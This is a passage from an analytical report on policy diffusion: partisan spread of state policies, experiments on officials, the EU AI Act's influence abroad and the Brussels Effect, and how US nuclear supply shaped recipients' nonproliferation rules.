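A policy's success elsewhere doesn't seem to overcome this partisan divide. DellaVigna and Kim classified 37 policies by whether economists had found that they worked. Since 2000, party control has predicted the spread of effective policies (β = 0.59) about as strongly as the spread of those with no effect, bad effects or mixed ones (β = 0.62). The sample is small, and legislators often voted before the evaluations existed.

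DellaVigna and Kim say that most of these findings are descriptive. States under the same party may follow each other, but they may also respond to the same lobbyists or receive the same draft bills from groups such as the American Legislative Exchange Council. Their strongest causal evidence comes from states where one party took full control. Between 1990 and 2020, the yearly chance of adopting policies that suited that party then rose by about two percentage points relative to policies that suited its opponents. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989. This shows that parties affected which policies states adopted, but it doesn't show that states influenced each other.

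### How much a rule achieves abroad

Counting adoptions doesn't measure how much they achieve. In *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* (2023), Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff estimated how much one country's carbon price raises the chance that others introduce one, then used simulations to estimate how much this would reduce emissions abroad. They found that for most countries, the reductions abroad could be larger than those at home.

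This is encouraging for early adopters, but the result partly reflects how little small countries emit. A country that produces 0.5% of the world's emissions can cut no more than that at home, so even a slightly higher chance that a large emitter follows may reduce expected emissions more. The estimate also depends on the adoption model. If part of the measured link between countries comes from common causes, such as a shared shift in public opinion, the benefit abroad is smaller than estimated. And because nearly every country burns fossil fuels, the study measures what a country gains by regulating early and doesn't compare countries that use fossil fuels with countries that abstain.

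### Experiments on officials

Researchers can avoid the problem of common causes by running experiments that randomly vary what officials see. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Butler and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in surveys of American municipal officials, who read about other cities' zoning and home-foreclosure policies and could ask to learn more. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were more willing if they read that it had worked, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Even officials who would normally favour the policy were less interested in learning from the opposing party.

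Officials might express loyalty to their party in a survey but behave differently at work. Pereira (2021), in *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, tested this in a real email campaign. In 2018 Welcoming America, a group that promotes the inclusion of immigrants, wrote to 18,741 local officials about its new certification programme. Salt Lake County in Utah had joined with support from both parties, so Pereira could truthfully send officials an endorsement from a Republican, a Democrat or both, chosen at random.

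In total, 38.3% of officials clicked on at least one link. Officials were 4.1 percentage points less likely to click when the other party endorsed the programme than when their own party did, a fall of about a tenth. An endorsement from both parties drew no more clicks than one from the other party alone, even in competitive districts, where voters tend to reward moderation. If officials had used the party label only to guess how left-wing or right-wing the programme was, joint support should have reassured them. Pereira thinks loyalty to one's own side is a better explanation, though he did not design the study to test it. Clicking on a link is also only weak evidence that an official would pass the policy.

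In *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, Cruz and Pereira reused these data to study distance and found that officials near Salt Lake County were no more interested than those far away. They also analysed an experiment in which 1,103 German local politicians received an invitation to an online seminar on climate policy from either a German or a British politician. The sender's nationality made no difference to their interest. Everyone in these studies received the information directly, so Cruz and Pereira conclude that governments probably learn from their neighbours because they hear more about them, not because they expect neighbours' policies to fit better. An early adopter could therefore extend its reach by publicising its rules in distant places. The experiments don't cover competition, where a neighbour matters because firms can move there.

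Only one of these experiments followed officials through to a change in policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), conducted with Brazil's national association of municipalities, studied 1,818 mayors who were due to attend the association's convention. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes, and about 38% of those invited came. A survey of municipal officials 15 to 24 months later found that 32% of municipalities in the control group used such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by ten percentage points, or roughly four points when averaged over everyone invited.

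In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. Officials would give up more of an experimental budget to see larger studies, and larger studies changed their beliefs more. Whether a study came from the United States or a developing country made no difference. About a quarter of officials did not change their beliefs at all.

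These results show that evidence can change policy, but the conditions were favourable. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, several randomised trials supported them, and a trusted nonpartisan association hosted the session. The mayors may also have responded to the suggestion itself rather than the research behind it. An early adopter of rules for a dangerous technology would rarely have such evidence, because researchers cannot run a randomised trial to test whether rules prevent a rare catastrophe.

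### When the audience dislikes the early adopter

An early adopter should expect less influence over an audience that dislikes its politics, but estimates of how much less vary. If a state has a 5% yearly chance of adopting when the measure for same-party states is 0, DellaVigna and Kim's estimates for the 2010s imply a chance of about 2.7% when the measure is −1 and 9.1% when it is +1. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, 24% of states would adopt in the unfavourable case and 61% in the favourable one. Pereira's experiment found a much smaller penalty, a drop of about a tenth in officials' interest.

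The two figures measure different things. Pereira changed only the party label in a single email, while the state data combine the label's effect with that of whatever else same-party governments share, including donors, advisers and draft bills. A small loss of interest might also grow as a proposal moves from an official's inbox through committees and votes. Still, the gap between the figures suggests that much of the party pattern comes from these shared factors rather than from states refusing to learn from their opponents. A government with unpopular politics can probably still get officials elsewhere to consider its policies, even if it can't get them passed into law there.

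Supporters of a rule can seek an endorsement from their audience's party. In Pereira's experiment, an endorsement from that party alone helped, but adding an ally from the party to a joint statement did not. Volden, Butler and colleagues found that emphasising a policy's success could make sceptical officials more willing to learn. A neutral body may also spread a rule more widely than its original author could, as the Brazilian association did with research on tax letters.

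A safety rule is also likely to spread further if others adopt it before it becomes associated with one party. Party divisions vary between subjects and can appear quickly. State vaccination requirements adopted since 1980 had spread without regard to party, but when states responded to COVID-19, party control strongly predicted which ones adopted measures such as school closures and mask rules. State AI guidance for schools had not divided along party lines by 2026. Memon and colleagues found no significant link between the share of Democrats in a state's legislature and which fairness and responsible-use topics its guidance covered, although the sample was small and the guidance isn't binding.

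These studies measure how rules spread and seldom measure the effect of using a technology. Most of the 602 state policies, which include voter registration by post and rules on guardianship, don't regulate a technology that a state could choose to use. A direct test would estimate one β for adoption by linked governments that use the technology and another for adoption by those that don't. Users would have more influence if their β were larger after accounting for wealth, market size and how early they acted. American states offer little basis for this comparison because they mostly use the same technologies. Countries differ more, but only a few use technologies such as nuclear power, and many of those are also rich and have large markets.

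## Does influence come from using the technology or from market size?

The European Union (EU) passed a broad AI law in 2024, although none of the leading frontier AI companies has its headquarters there. If firms and governments elsewhere follow its rules, a large market can give influence without a leading industry. Because the EU uses AI, its experience can show whether a government needs to lead in building a technology to have influence, but not whether it could have influence without using the technology at all. So far, the EU's market has clearly changed how firms worldwide handle personal data, but the evidence that it has changed how they build AI is much weaker.

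### From the California effect to the Brussels Effect

California may set stricter limits on car exhaust than the US federal government does. Carmakers wanted to sell in the largest state market, so they built cars that met its limits, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. It works because a company that has already paid to meet a strict rule gains if its rivals must meet it too, so it may stop opposing the rule elsewhere or even lobby for it. Companies in Michigan designed most of the cars, so California's influence came from buying them.

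Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea to the EU and named it the Brussels Effect. The effect is de facto when firms apply EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper or simpler, and de jure when other legislatures copy the rules. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, adds two more routes that people often confuse with these. Some EU laws bind foreign firms whose actions have effects in Europe, and EU rules can also become part of treaties and technical standards. An American company that follows EU law for its European customers may only be obeying a law that binds it. It shows a de facto effect only if it also applies EU rules to customers elsewhere.

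Bradford lists five conditions for the de facto effect. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce good rules, and stricter standards than other countries. Its targets must be inelastic, meaning they can't escape the rule by moving. The product or its production must be non-divisible, so that making separate versions for different markets is impractical or expensive.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turn these conditions into two business decisions. A firm first decides whether the European market is still worth serving under the new rule. If it stays, it has to build a compliant product, and it then decides whether to sell that product everywhere. Leaving aside customers who would pay more for a compliant product, it does so if:

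cost of keeping a second version > extra running costs of compliance abroad + profit lost abroad

The fixed cost of designing the compliant product doesn't affect whether the firm sells it everywhere, because the firm has already paid that cost to stay in Europe. Suppose maintaining a second version would cost €40 million a year, and complying outside Europe would add €10 million in running costs. If the compliant product is slightly less attractive and the firm loses 1% of its €2 billion profit outside Europe, selling that product everywhere costs €30 million in total, so the firm sells one version. If it loses 2%, the total is €50 million, and the firm keeps two versions.

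### How well AI models fit the conditions

Europe easily meets the first condition for American firms. According to figures that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, the United States sold the EU $31 billion of information and communications services in 2019, plus up to $196 billion of other services that firms could deliver digitally. The EU has less influence over Chinese companies. When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, most of the dominant ones operated only in China, and those that operated abroad tended to have separate products for foreign markets already.

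The EU's power to regulate AI is stronger in law than in practice. Its AI Office can demand information from developers, run its own evaluations and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's could act on its findings. But the paper also cites a warning that the office has too few resources, which could leave companies to lead in implementing its rules.

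European rules are also stricter than those in most other countries. The main exception is China, which regulated recommendation algorithms earlier than the EU and more strictly in some respects. In the EU, fines for the most serious breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Consumers are inelastic targets because they stay in Europe wherever a developer has its headquarters. But a developer can withhold or delay a product. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere* reports a survey in which 60% of technology firms said they had waited longer for access to frontier models. The institute has ties to investors and reports the survey second-hand, so the figure is weak evidence. Withholding products still gives developers bargaining power that a maker of ordinary goods with many competitors would lack.

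Non-divisibility is the most doubtful condition for AI. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that limiting compliance to Europe is cheaper for companies under EU AI rules than under data protection law. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else a short summary. The second set of documents adds little to the cost of building the model. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which builds on companies' own safety frameworks, apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost so much that companies that sign the Code would follow it worldwide.

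Both arguments can be right about different duties. If a rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, the developer needs to run the test only once, and customers everywhere benefit from any flaw it fixes. If a rule requires a label on AI-generated images, the developer can show the label only to Europeans. Filters that block certain answers also seem easy to vary by country. The de facto effect should therefore be strongest for rules about training and testing, which also matter most for catastrophic risks.

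### Data protection as the standard success

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people in the EU rights over data that companies hold about them. Complying often meant rebuilding the systems that collected, stored and deleted data. Once a company had done that, it had little reason to maintain a weaker system for everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. This is good evidence of a de facto effect because firms offered these rights to people whom the GDPR did not protect.

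Legislatures copied the GDPR too. By 2021 six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted similar rules. China's privacy law of that year gives citizens GDPR-like protection against private companies, though not against the state. Market size is one possible cause, but some scholars attribute the earlier spread of European data rules to a Council of Europe treaty that preceded and influenced the EU's first data protection directive. Countries outside the Council could join the treaty, so a government that adopted such rules might have been following the treaty rather than the EU.

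The two effects also seem to have happened largely separately. In Vogel's account, companies that already meet a strict rule help spread it into law. Some large technology companies did call for an American equivalent of the GDPR, but Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had shown companies spreading a rule this way for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. Greenleaf likewise attributes the GDPR's spread among legislatures to direct copying, not to firms' worldwide compliance.

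Neither effect guarantees much change in practice. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which had led to little litigation in Europe. But the GDPR shows that a government can change an industry it does not lead, since the largest companies it affected were American.

### What forecasters expected of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The final law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, sets detailed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and requires little of most others. It also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue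 otherwise. The law applies to any company, wherever it is based, whose models or systems reach users in the EU.

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecasts in August 2022, when the law was still a draft and did not yet cover general-purpose models separately. They expected both kinds of Brussels Effect for parts of the law, and a stronger effect than any from Washington or Beijing. Alex Engler, more sceptical, wrote in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that year that the law would matter for global markets, but that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard. Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in Europe and generally comply with the law even at home.

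| Forecast by Siegmann and Anderljung in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms would probably sell some EU-compliant high-risk systems worldwide, such as medical devices and perhaps software for managing workers | Untested, because the EU has postponed the duties |
| Some general-purpose models would probably follow EU rules worldwide | Duties have applied since August 2025, but there is little direct evidence on conduct outside Europe |
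| Smaller trading partners without large AI companies might copy the law | Brazil and Chile drafted similar bills, but neither had passed by the end of July 2026 |
| The US federal government probably would not copy it, but states such as California might | There is no broad federal AI law; California passed its own, with different categories of harm |
| China might use it as a blueprint, but was already writing its own rules | China has separate rules for algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI instead of one AI law |

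Engler's forecast has been more accurate than Siegmann and Anderljung's on legislation. It is too early to tell whose is more accurate on firms' behaviour, because the duties that Siegmann and Anderljung considered most likely to spread do not yet apply.

### What it means when a company cites the Act

A July 2026 analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation seemed to show a Brussels Effect already under way. It covered 2,973 companies, and 47% of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. American companies made up 35% of this group, the largest share of any country. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* that the foundation called the effect "visible" but "not yet broad-based".

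The 47% is a share of only about 205 companies, because just 13% of the sample cited any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. Roughly 96 of the 205 were outside the EU, or 3% of the whole sample. The sample also contained far more companies from outside Europe than from within it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), based on almost the same set of companies, lists 676 from Europe excluding Britain. If all 676 were in the EU, about 16% of EU companies cited the Act, compared with about 4% of the others. Some of the 676 were Swiss or Norwegian, so the true gap is slightly wider.

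Many of the foreign companies probably had to follow the Act. Hajdari writes that they have no legal obligation to do so, but also explains that the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. One in five American IT companies in the sample cited it, and such companies often have European customers. Their citations may show only that they know which laws apply to them.

Citing a law is also weak evidence of changed conduct. The foundation used a language model to read companies' public documents, had analysts check at least a tenth of the sample, and invited the companies to correct the results. The data therefore mostly reflect what companies chose to publish. In the full sample, 40% reported oversight of AI by their board or a committee, but only 2.7% reported keeping a register of their AI models. Among the 836 companies that reported assessing the impact of their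 AI, 71% disclosed no policy for human oversight, though some may have controls that they don't publish.

Companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than EU companies on strategy and board-level oversight. This could reflect their size rather than the law. The largest companies in the sample were nearly twice as likely as the smallest to have an AI strategy, and 45% of the largest were North American.

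A better test would repeat the GDPR study's approach by comparing what the same company offers in Europe and elsewhere, for example whether an American job applicant gets the same explanation of an automated decision as a German one. Researchers could also check whether the company changed its product after the European rule took effect. Some American companies responded to earlier EU laws on digital services by redesigning only the European version, according to The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* The EU also has to get companies to comply in Europe before they can extend the same practices elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* accuses large developers of evading the AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of their training data.

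### What other governments have enacted

Few legislatures have copied the Act. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) singled out Peru as having followed the EU's model and found similar bills only in Canada and Brazil. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred lighter rules or existing law. Norway is incorporating the Act, but this is weak evidence of the Act's appeal because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members routinely adopt the EU's market rules. The table shows where the four most relevant countries stood at the end of July 2026.

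| Country | Similarity to the EU's law | Important difference | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | Duties based on risk, and a training threshold for the most powerful models | Light checks before launch, and fines of at most 30 million won (about €21,000) | In force, with a detailed decree from January 2026 |
| **Brazil** | A bill that sorts AI systems into levels of risk | Industry pressure has already weakened some of the high-risk rules | The Senate approved the bill in late 2024, but it has not become law; binding rules cover areas such as courts and elections |
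| **Canada** | A 2022 bill that resembled the EU's approach | Parliament never passed it | The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended |
| **Peru** | Two AI laws that echo the EU's | Weak oversight; its only rules specific to general-purpose AI are prohibitions | Enacted, including a binding criminal statute |

South Korea is the most important case because it has a substantial technology industry and a binding law. It borrowed the EU's language of risk but changed the substance. Its category includes only models that meet a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, are state of the art, and pose a severe enough risk. The EU therefore presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while South Korea's category excludes it. California's law on frontier AI also uses 10²⁶. A government can take the general idea of a threshold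 from one place and the number from another, though the matching figures don't prove that South Korea copied California.

Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern across nineteen countries and the EU, none of which they counted as home to a frontier developer. They looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of the 85 binding provisions. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models.

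The shared subjects are only weak evidence of EU influence. Governments also drew on principles from the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, so their method was likely to find similarities to it. Other common language may predate the Act. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) found that 68 of 74 national strategies endorsed the ethical use of AI, but that they differed much more over human rights and public participation. By the end of 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act, 49 countries had published strategies.

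A country's laws can also understate the rules its companies follow. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction, even though it isn't binding. Another expert said Switzerland lacks rules because it relies on the AI Act's reach abroad. If the Act already makes Swiss exporters comply, the government has less need for a law of its own, and counting only the laws that copy the Act would miss some of the EU's influence.

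*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act's impact abroad fits a different model, experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions share broad goals, try different methods and revise them based on one another's results. This model describes South Korea better than simple copying does, though it predicts less about whose rules will spread.

A smaller market can also influence a larger one. According to the ODI's *Bye-bye Brussels Effect. Hello, Beijing Effect!*, the EU's proposed law on children's online safety borrows from Australia's restrictions on access to social media and from Chinese rules for minors. Australia has about 27 million people and the EU about 450 million, so fear of losing the Australian market is unlikely to explain why the EU borrowed from Australia.

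### Did postponing the high-risk rules weaken the EU's example?

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

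Critics thought the delay would damage the EU's standing. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned in January that it would weaken one of Europe's main strengths in digital policy. *Reading Between the Lines*, by the law firm King & Spalding, argued that a regulator has a "structural deficiency" in its framework if it needs more time before its own rules take effect.

The delay plausibly reduces the EU's influence because companies have less reason to build compliant high-risk products now, so they have no compliant version to sell elsewhere. Other governments also have to wait at least sixteen months longer to see whether the rules work and what they cost. They may even conclude from the delay that an experienced regulator could not get its technical standards and institutions ready in time.

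But the postponement can't explain why so few countries had copied the law before it. By then Canada's bill had lapsed and CEPA had found little interest elsewhere. CEPA gave other reasons, including the law's complexity, the high cost of checks before launch and the EU's decision to move ahead of international negotiations. Many governments also expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas almost all agreed on the need to protect privacy. If that optimism about AI was the main obstacle, few countries would have copied the Act even if the EU had kept to its original timetable. More might copy it after a serious accident, since it would then be one of the few complete texts available.

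### Who pays for the EU's influence?

Influence through market access doesn't require other countries' consent, and some of the costs fall outside Europe. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the Act imposes significant compliance costs on American firms, and that these costs and the risk of fines could deter investment and help China catch up. The estimate of harm depends on how much of the cost is for paperwork and how much is for safety work that a careful company would do anyway.

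A similar objection applies more strongly to poorer countries. A large American company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in sales, but a start-up in Nairobi that wants European customers can't. Kenya's government had no vote on the Act, and Schwab and colleagues note that no state in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

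However, some of the most demanding AI bills in the study come from poorer countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills with binding duties for developers. A common standard could also save these countries' exporters from complying with a different law in every market. The burden of compliance depends partly on whether the EU accepts assessments that companies carry out in their own countries and helps smaller firms with the paperwork.

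### Does the EU need its own frontier developers?

Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that the EU's position is weaker than the success of the GDPR suggests. Earlier EU rules spread while foreign governments paid them little attention. AI is now a strategic priority in Washington, so enforcing the AI Act against an American developer could start a political dispute. A country with no frontier developer also has none to tax or license, and it suffers disruption from AI while receiving few of the gains.

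Dependence makes this problem worse. According to Funcas, the EU relies far more on American digital services than the United States relies on European ones. Heavy European spending gives American companies a reason to comply, but a threat to exclude their models is hard to believe if European hospitals and banks can't work without them. Bradford's first condition, a large market, therefore gives a government bargaining power only if it could do without the product for a while or buy it from somebody else. A European frontier developer would give the EU another supplier, even if it never advised a regulator.

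Expertise is easier to obtain from outside. The AI Office has hired METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Britain has set up its own state body for testing models, the AI Security Institute, and developers give it access by agreement. Google DeepMind's London headquarters probably makes recruitment easier, though an American company owns it. Britain has not turned this expertise into binding rules for developers. Schwab and colleagues counted twelve binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, and none placed a duty on the companies that build the models.

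A domestic industry might also make a government less willing to regulate. In the study of middle powers, those with more developed AI industries tended to prefer voluntary rules, while several of the most demanding bills came from countries with smaller industries. South Korea is an exception, and Schwab and colleagues say they can't establish from their data whether the relationship is real. If it is, a European frontier developer would strengthen the EU's bargaining position with Washington and give it better information about the models, but would also have strong reasons to lobby Brussels for weaker rules.

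## Did supplying nuclear technology shape the rules of the recipients?

Governments that export reactors and fuel can cut off a supply that other countries depend on, whereas the European Union can refuse to buy an AI model but has no such supply to withhold. From the 1950s the United States offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted inspections and promised not to use it for weapons. This is the strongest historical evidence that participation brings influence, because American supply changed the rules that recipients followed and, in a few cases, helped to end weapons programmes. It also spread knowledge that could be useful for making a bomb, and American influence weakened as other suppliers took over the market.

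### How the exchange worked

Civilian and military nuclear programmes share two sensitive technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb.

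President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in a 1953 speech that launched the Atoms for Peace programme. Congress changed the law the next year to allow exports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. American officials expected the programme to bring influence. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a 1957 National Security Council report that predicted American pre-eminence in the field would "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards".

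The exchange has five steps:

1. The buyer signs a "123 agreement" with Washington, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. It promises peaceful use and agrees to ask for American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material covered by the agreement.
2. Congress reviews the agreement, which takes effect unless Congress blocks it.
3. American firms apply for licences to export reactors, parts and fuel.
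4. The buyer declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they count and measure, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. These checks are called safeguards.
5. If the buyer breaks its promises, the United States can stop the supply.

The last step has force because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two for decades. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light water reactors, by far the most common type. Jewell, Vetier and Garcia Cabrera, who studied cooperation agreements from 2000 to 2015, point out that governments often justify nuclear power as a route to energy security, even though it ties most of them to a few foreign suppliers for a long time.

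Early safeguards often covered only what the supplier had sold, and some early sales had no inspections at all. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for exports. In 1978 the United States required buyers to accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The group adopted the same requirement in 1992, so a country that wanted even one foreign reactor had to open the plants it had built itself to inspection.

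Suppliers needed to agree on conditions because a buyer could otherwise switch to a supplier with looser ones. Suppose an American reactor is worth $10 billion to a buyer, net of its price, and a rival's is worth $9 billion. If the rival sets no conditions, the buyer will accept American conditions only if they cost it less than $1 billion. If both suppliers set the same conditions, the buyer will accept them as long as they cost it less than $10 billion.

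### When the threat of a cut-off worked

Taiwan provides unusually direct evidence. It launched a nuclear weapons programme and, shortly afterwards in the 1970s, a nuclear energy programme that ran on American fuel. Taiwan was importing over 80% of its energy, mostly as oil. According to an account that Miller cites, Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over the country's nuclear programme. Most argued that Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

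Sweden became dependent on the United States despite planning to be independent. In the late 1940s it designed its energy programme to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But its reactors used American heavy water, and turning them to military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light water reactors made more financial sense. These needed enriched uranium from the United States, which required inspections and kept the price low to encourage the use of such reactors.

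Miller calls these easy cases because all three countries were allies or friends of the United States. In Taiwan and South Korea, threats to withdraw military protection and aid played a key role, and the United States could have made those threats without a nuclear industry. The record of the Taiwanese meeting shows that fuel also mattered, but it doesn't show that fuel alone would have been enough.

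The leverage failed elsewhere. France chose reactors that could produce weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, and Washington never threatened it with sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy goals took priority. South Africa's leaders thought that ending their weapons programme would not lift sanctions, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. A supplier therefore has to value the safety condition more than good relations with the customer, and the customer has to believe that complying will bring relief from sanctions.

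### Did civilian supply help spread the bomb?

Supplying reactors, even on strict terms, could have made the world more dangerous by giving more countries the means to build weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) concluded that it did. He analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries that received help were more likely to seek and to acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, had this effect.

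Miller asked more narrowly whether countries became more likely to seek weapons once they had a power reactor operating or under construction. His main dataset has one entry per country per year from 1954 to 2000. He also compared how often weapons programmes succeeded, how often they faced American sanctions, and how well US intelligence judged their progress.

| Measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
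|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting reactors in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Countries seeking weapons that acquired them | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Years of a weapons programme in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |

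The first two rows point in opposite directions because there were so few weapons programmes. The percentages in the first row represent about four weapons programmes started in countries with energy programmes and eleven in countries without them. One of the four was Iran's, and its reactor project was dormant when it began seeking weapons. Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which accounted for wealth and industry or for politics and security. Seven suggested that energy programmes made countries less likely to seek weapons, but none of the nine estimates was distinguishable from zero. One of the models that accounted for wealth and industry implied that having an energy programme raised a country's odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 40%. The data are too thin to rule out an increase of that size, so the results are better evidence against a large effect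 than against any effect.

Miller thinks energy programmes have two political effects that offset the technical help. They attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and give a country more to lose from sanctions. The last two rows of the table support the first effect, although the intelligence figures come from only 60 declassified assessments. Closer attention did not make the assessments much more accurate. Analysts more often overestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors.

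The two findings can both be true. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They could gain training and contacts without depending on foreign fuel, and a supplier can't take back what engineers have learned by cutting off fuel. On this reading, civilian assistance raises the risk when it mainly transfers knowledge, and conditional supply limits the risk when it also creates lasting dependence.

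Neither study estimates what would have happened if the United States had refused to export nuclear technology. Some buyers would have gone to Britain, Canada, France or the Soviet Union instead, and others might have stayed out of nuclear power. The countries that received help were also not a random group. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) found that suppliers mostly chose their customers for strategic reasons, and found very little support for the idea that concern about weapons guided their choices. This makes it less likely that suppliers traded mainly to gain influence over safety, even if they sometimes gained it.

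Many recipients also came close to a bomb without acquiring one. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries, 15 of them with energy programmes, developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities but did not acquire nuclear weapons. Some research, including work by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, suggests that such countries gain bargaining power from being able to build a weapon fairly quickly, so a supplier can end up giving its customer leverage.

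### The promise that the Emirates made

In 2008, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, to reassure other countries about its nuclear plans. Its 2009 agreement with the United States made this policy legally binding. American officials came to call the commitment the "gold standard", because enrichment and reprocessing can produce bomb material, and inspectors have far less to worry about in a country that has reactors but neither technology. Making the promise binding was real influence, but less than if the United States had persuaded a reluctant buyer.

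The UAE then ordered its four reactors from South Korea. The Korean design included American technology, so the agreement with Washington still mattered. A country can therefore have leverage without winning the main contract if it controls technology the winner needs.

Few buyers have followed the UAE. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the standard. The objections are about rights and security more than money, since most governments have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* reports that Saudi Arabia insists on keeping the enrichment rights it believes it has under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Saudi leaders have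 also threatened to seek a bomb if Iran gets one, which gives them a reason to keep the option of enriching uranium.

The UAE's own promise is conditional too, because it can ask to revise its agreement if the United States gives a neighbour more permissive terms. This clause probably made the promise easier to accept in 2009, but it also allows a concession to one buyer to loosen the rules for another.

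### Where the Saudi agreement stands

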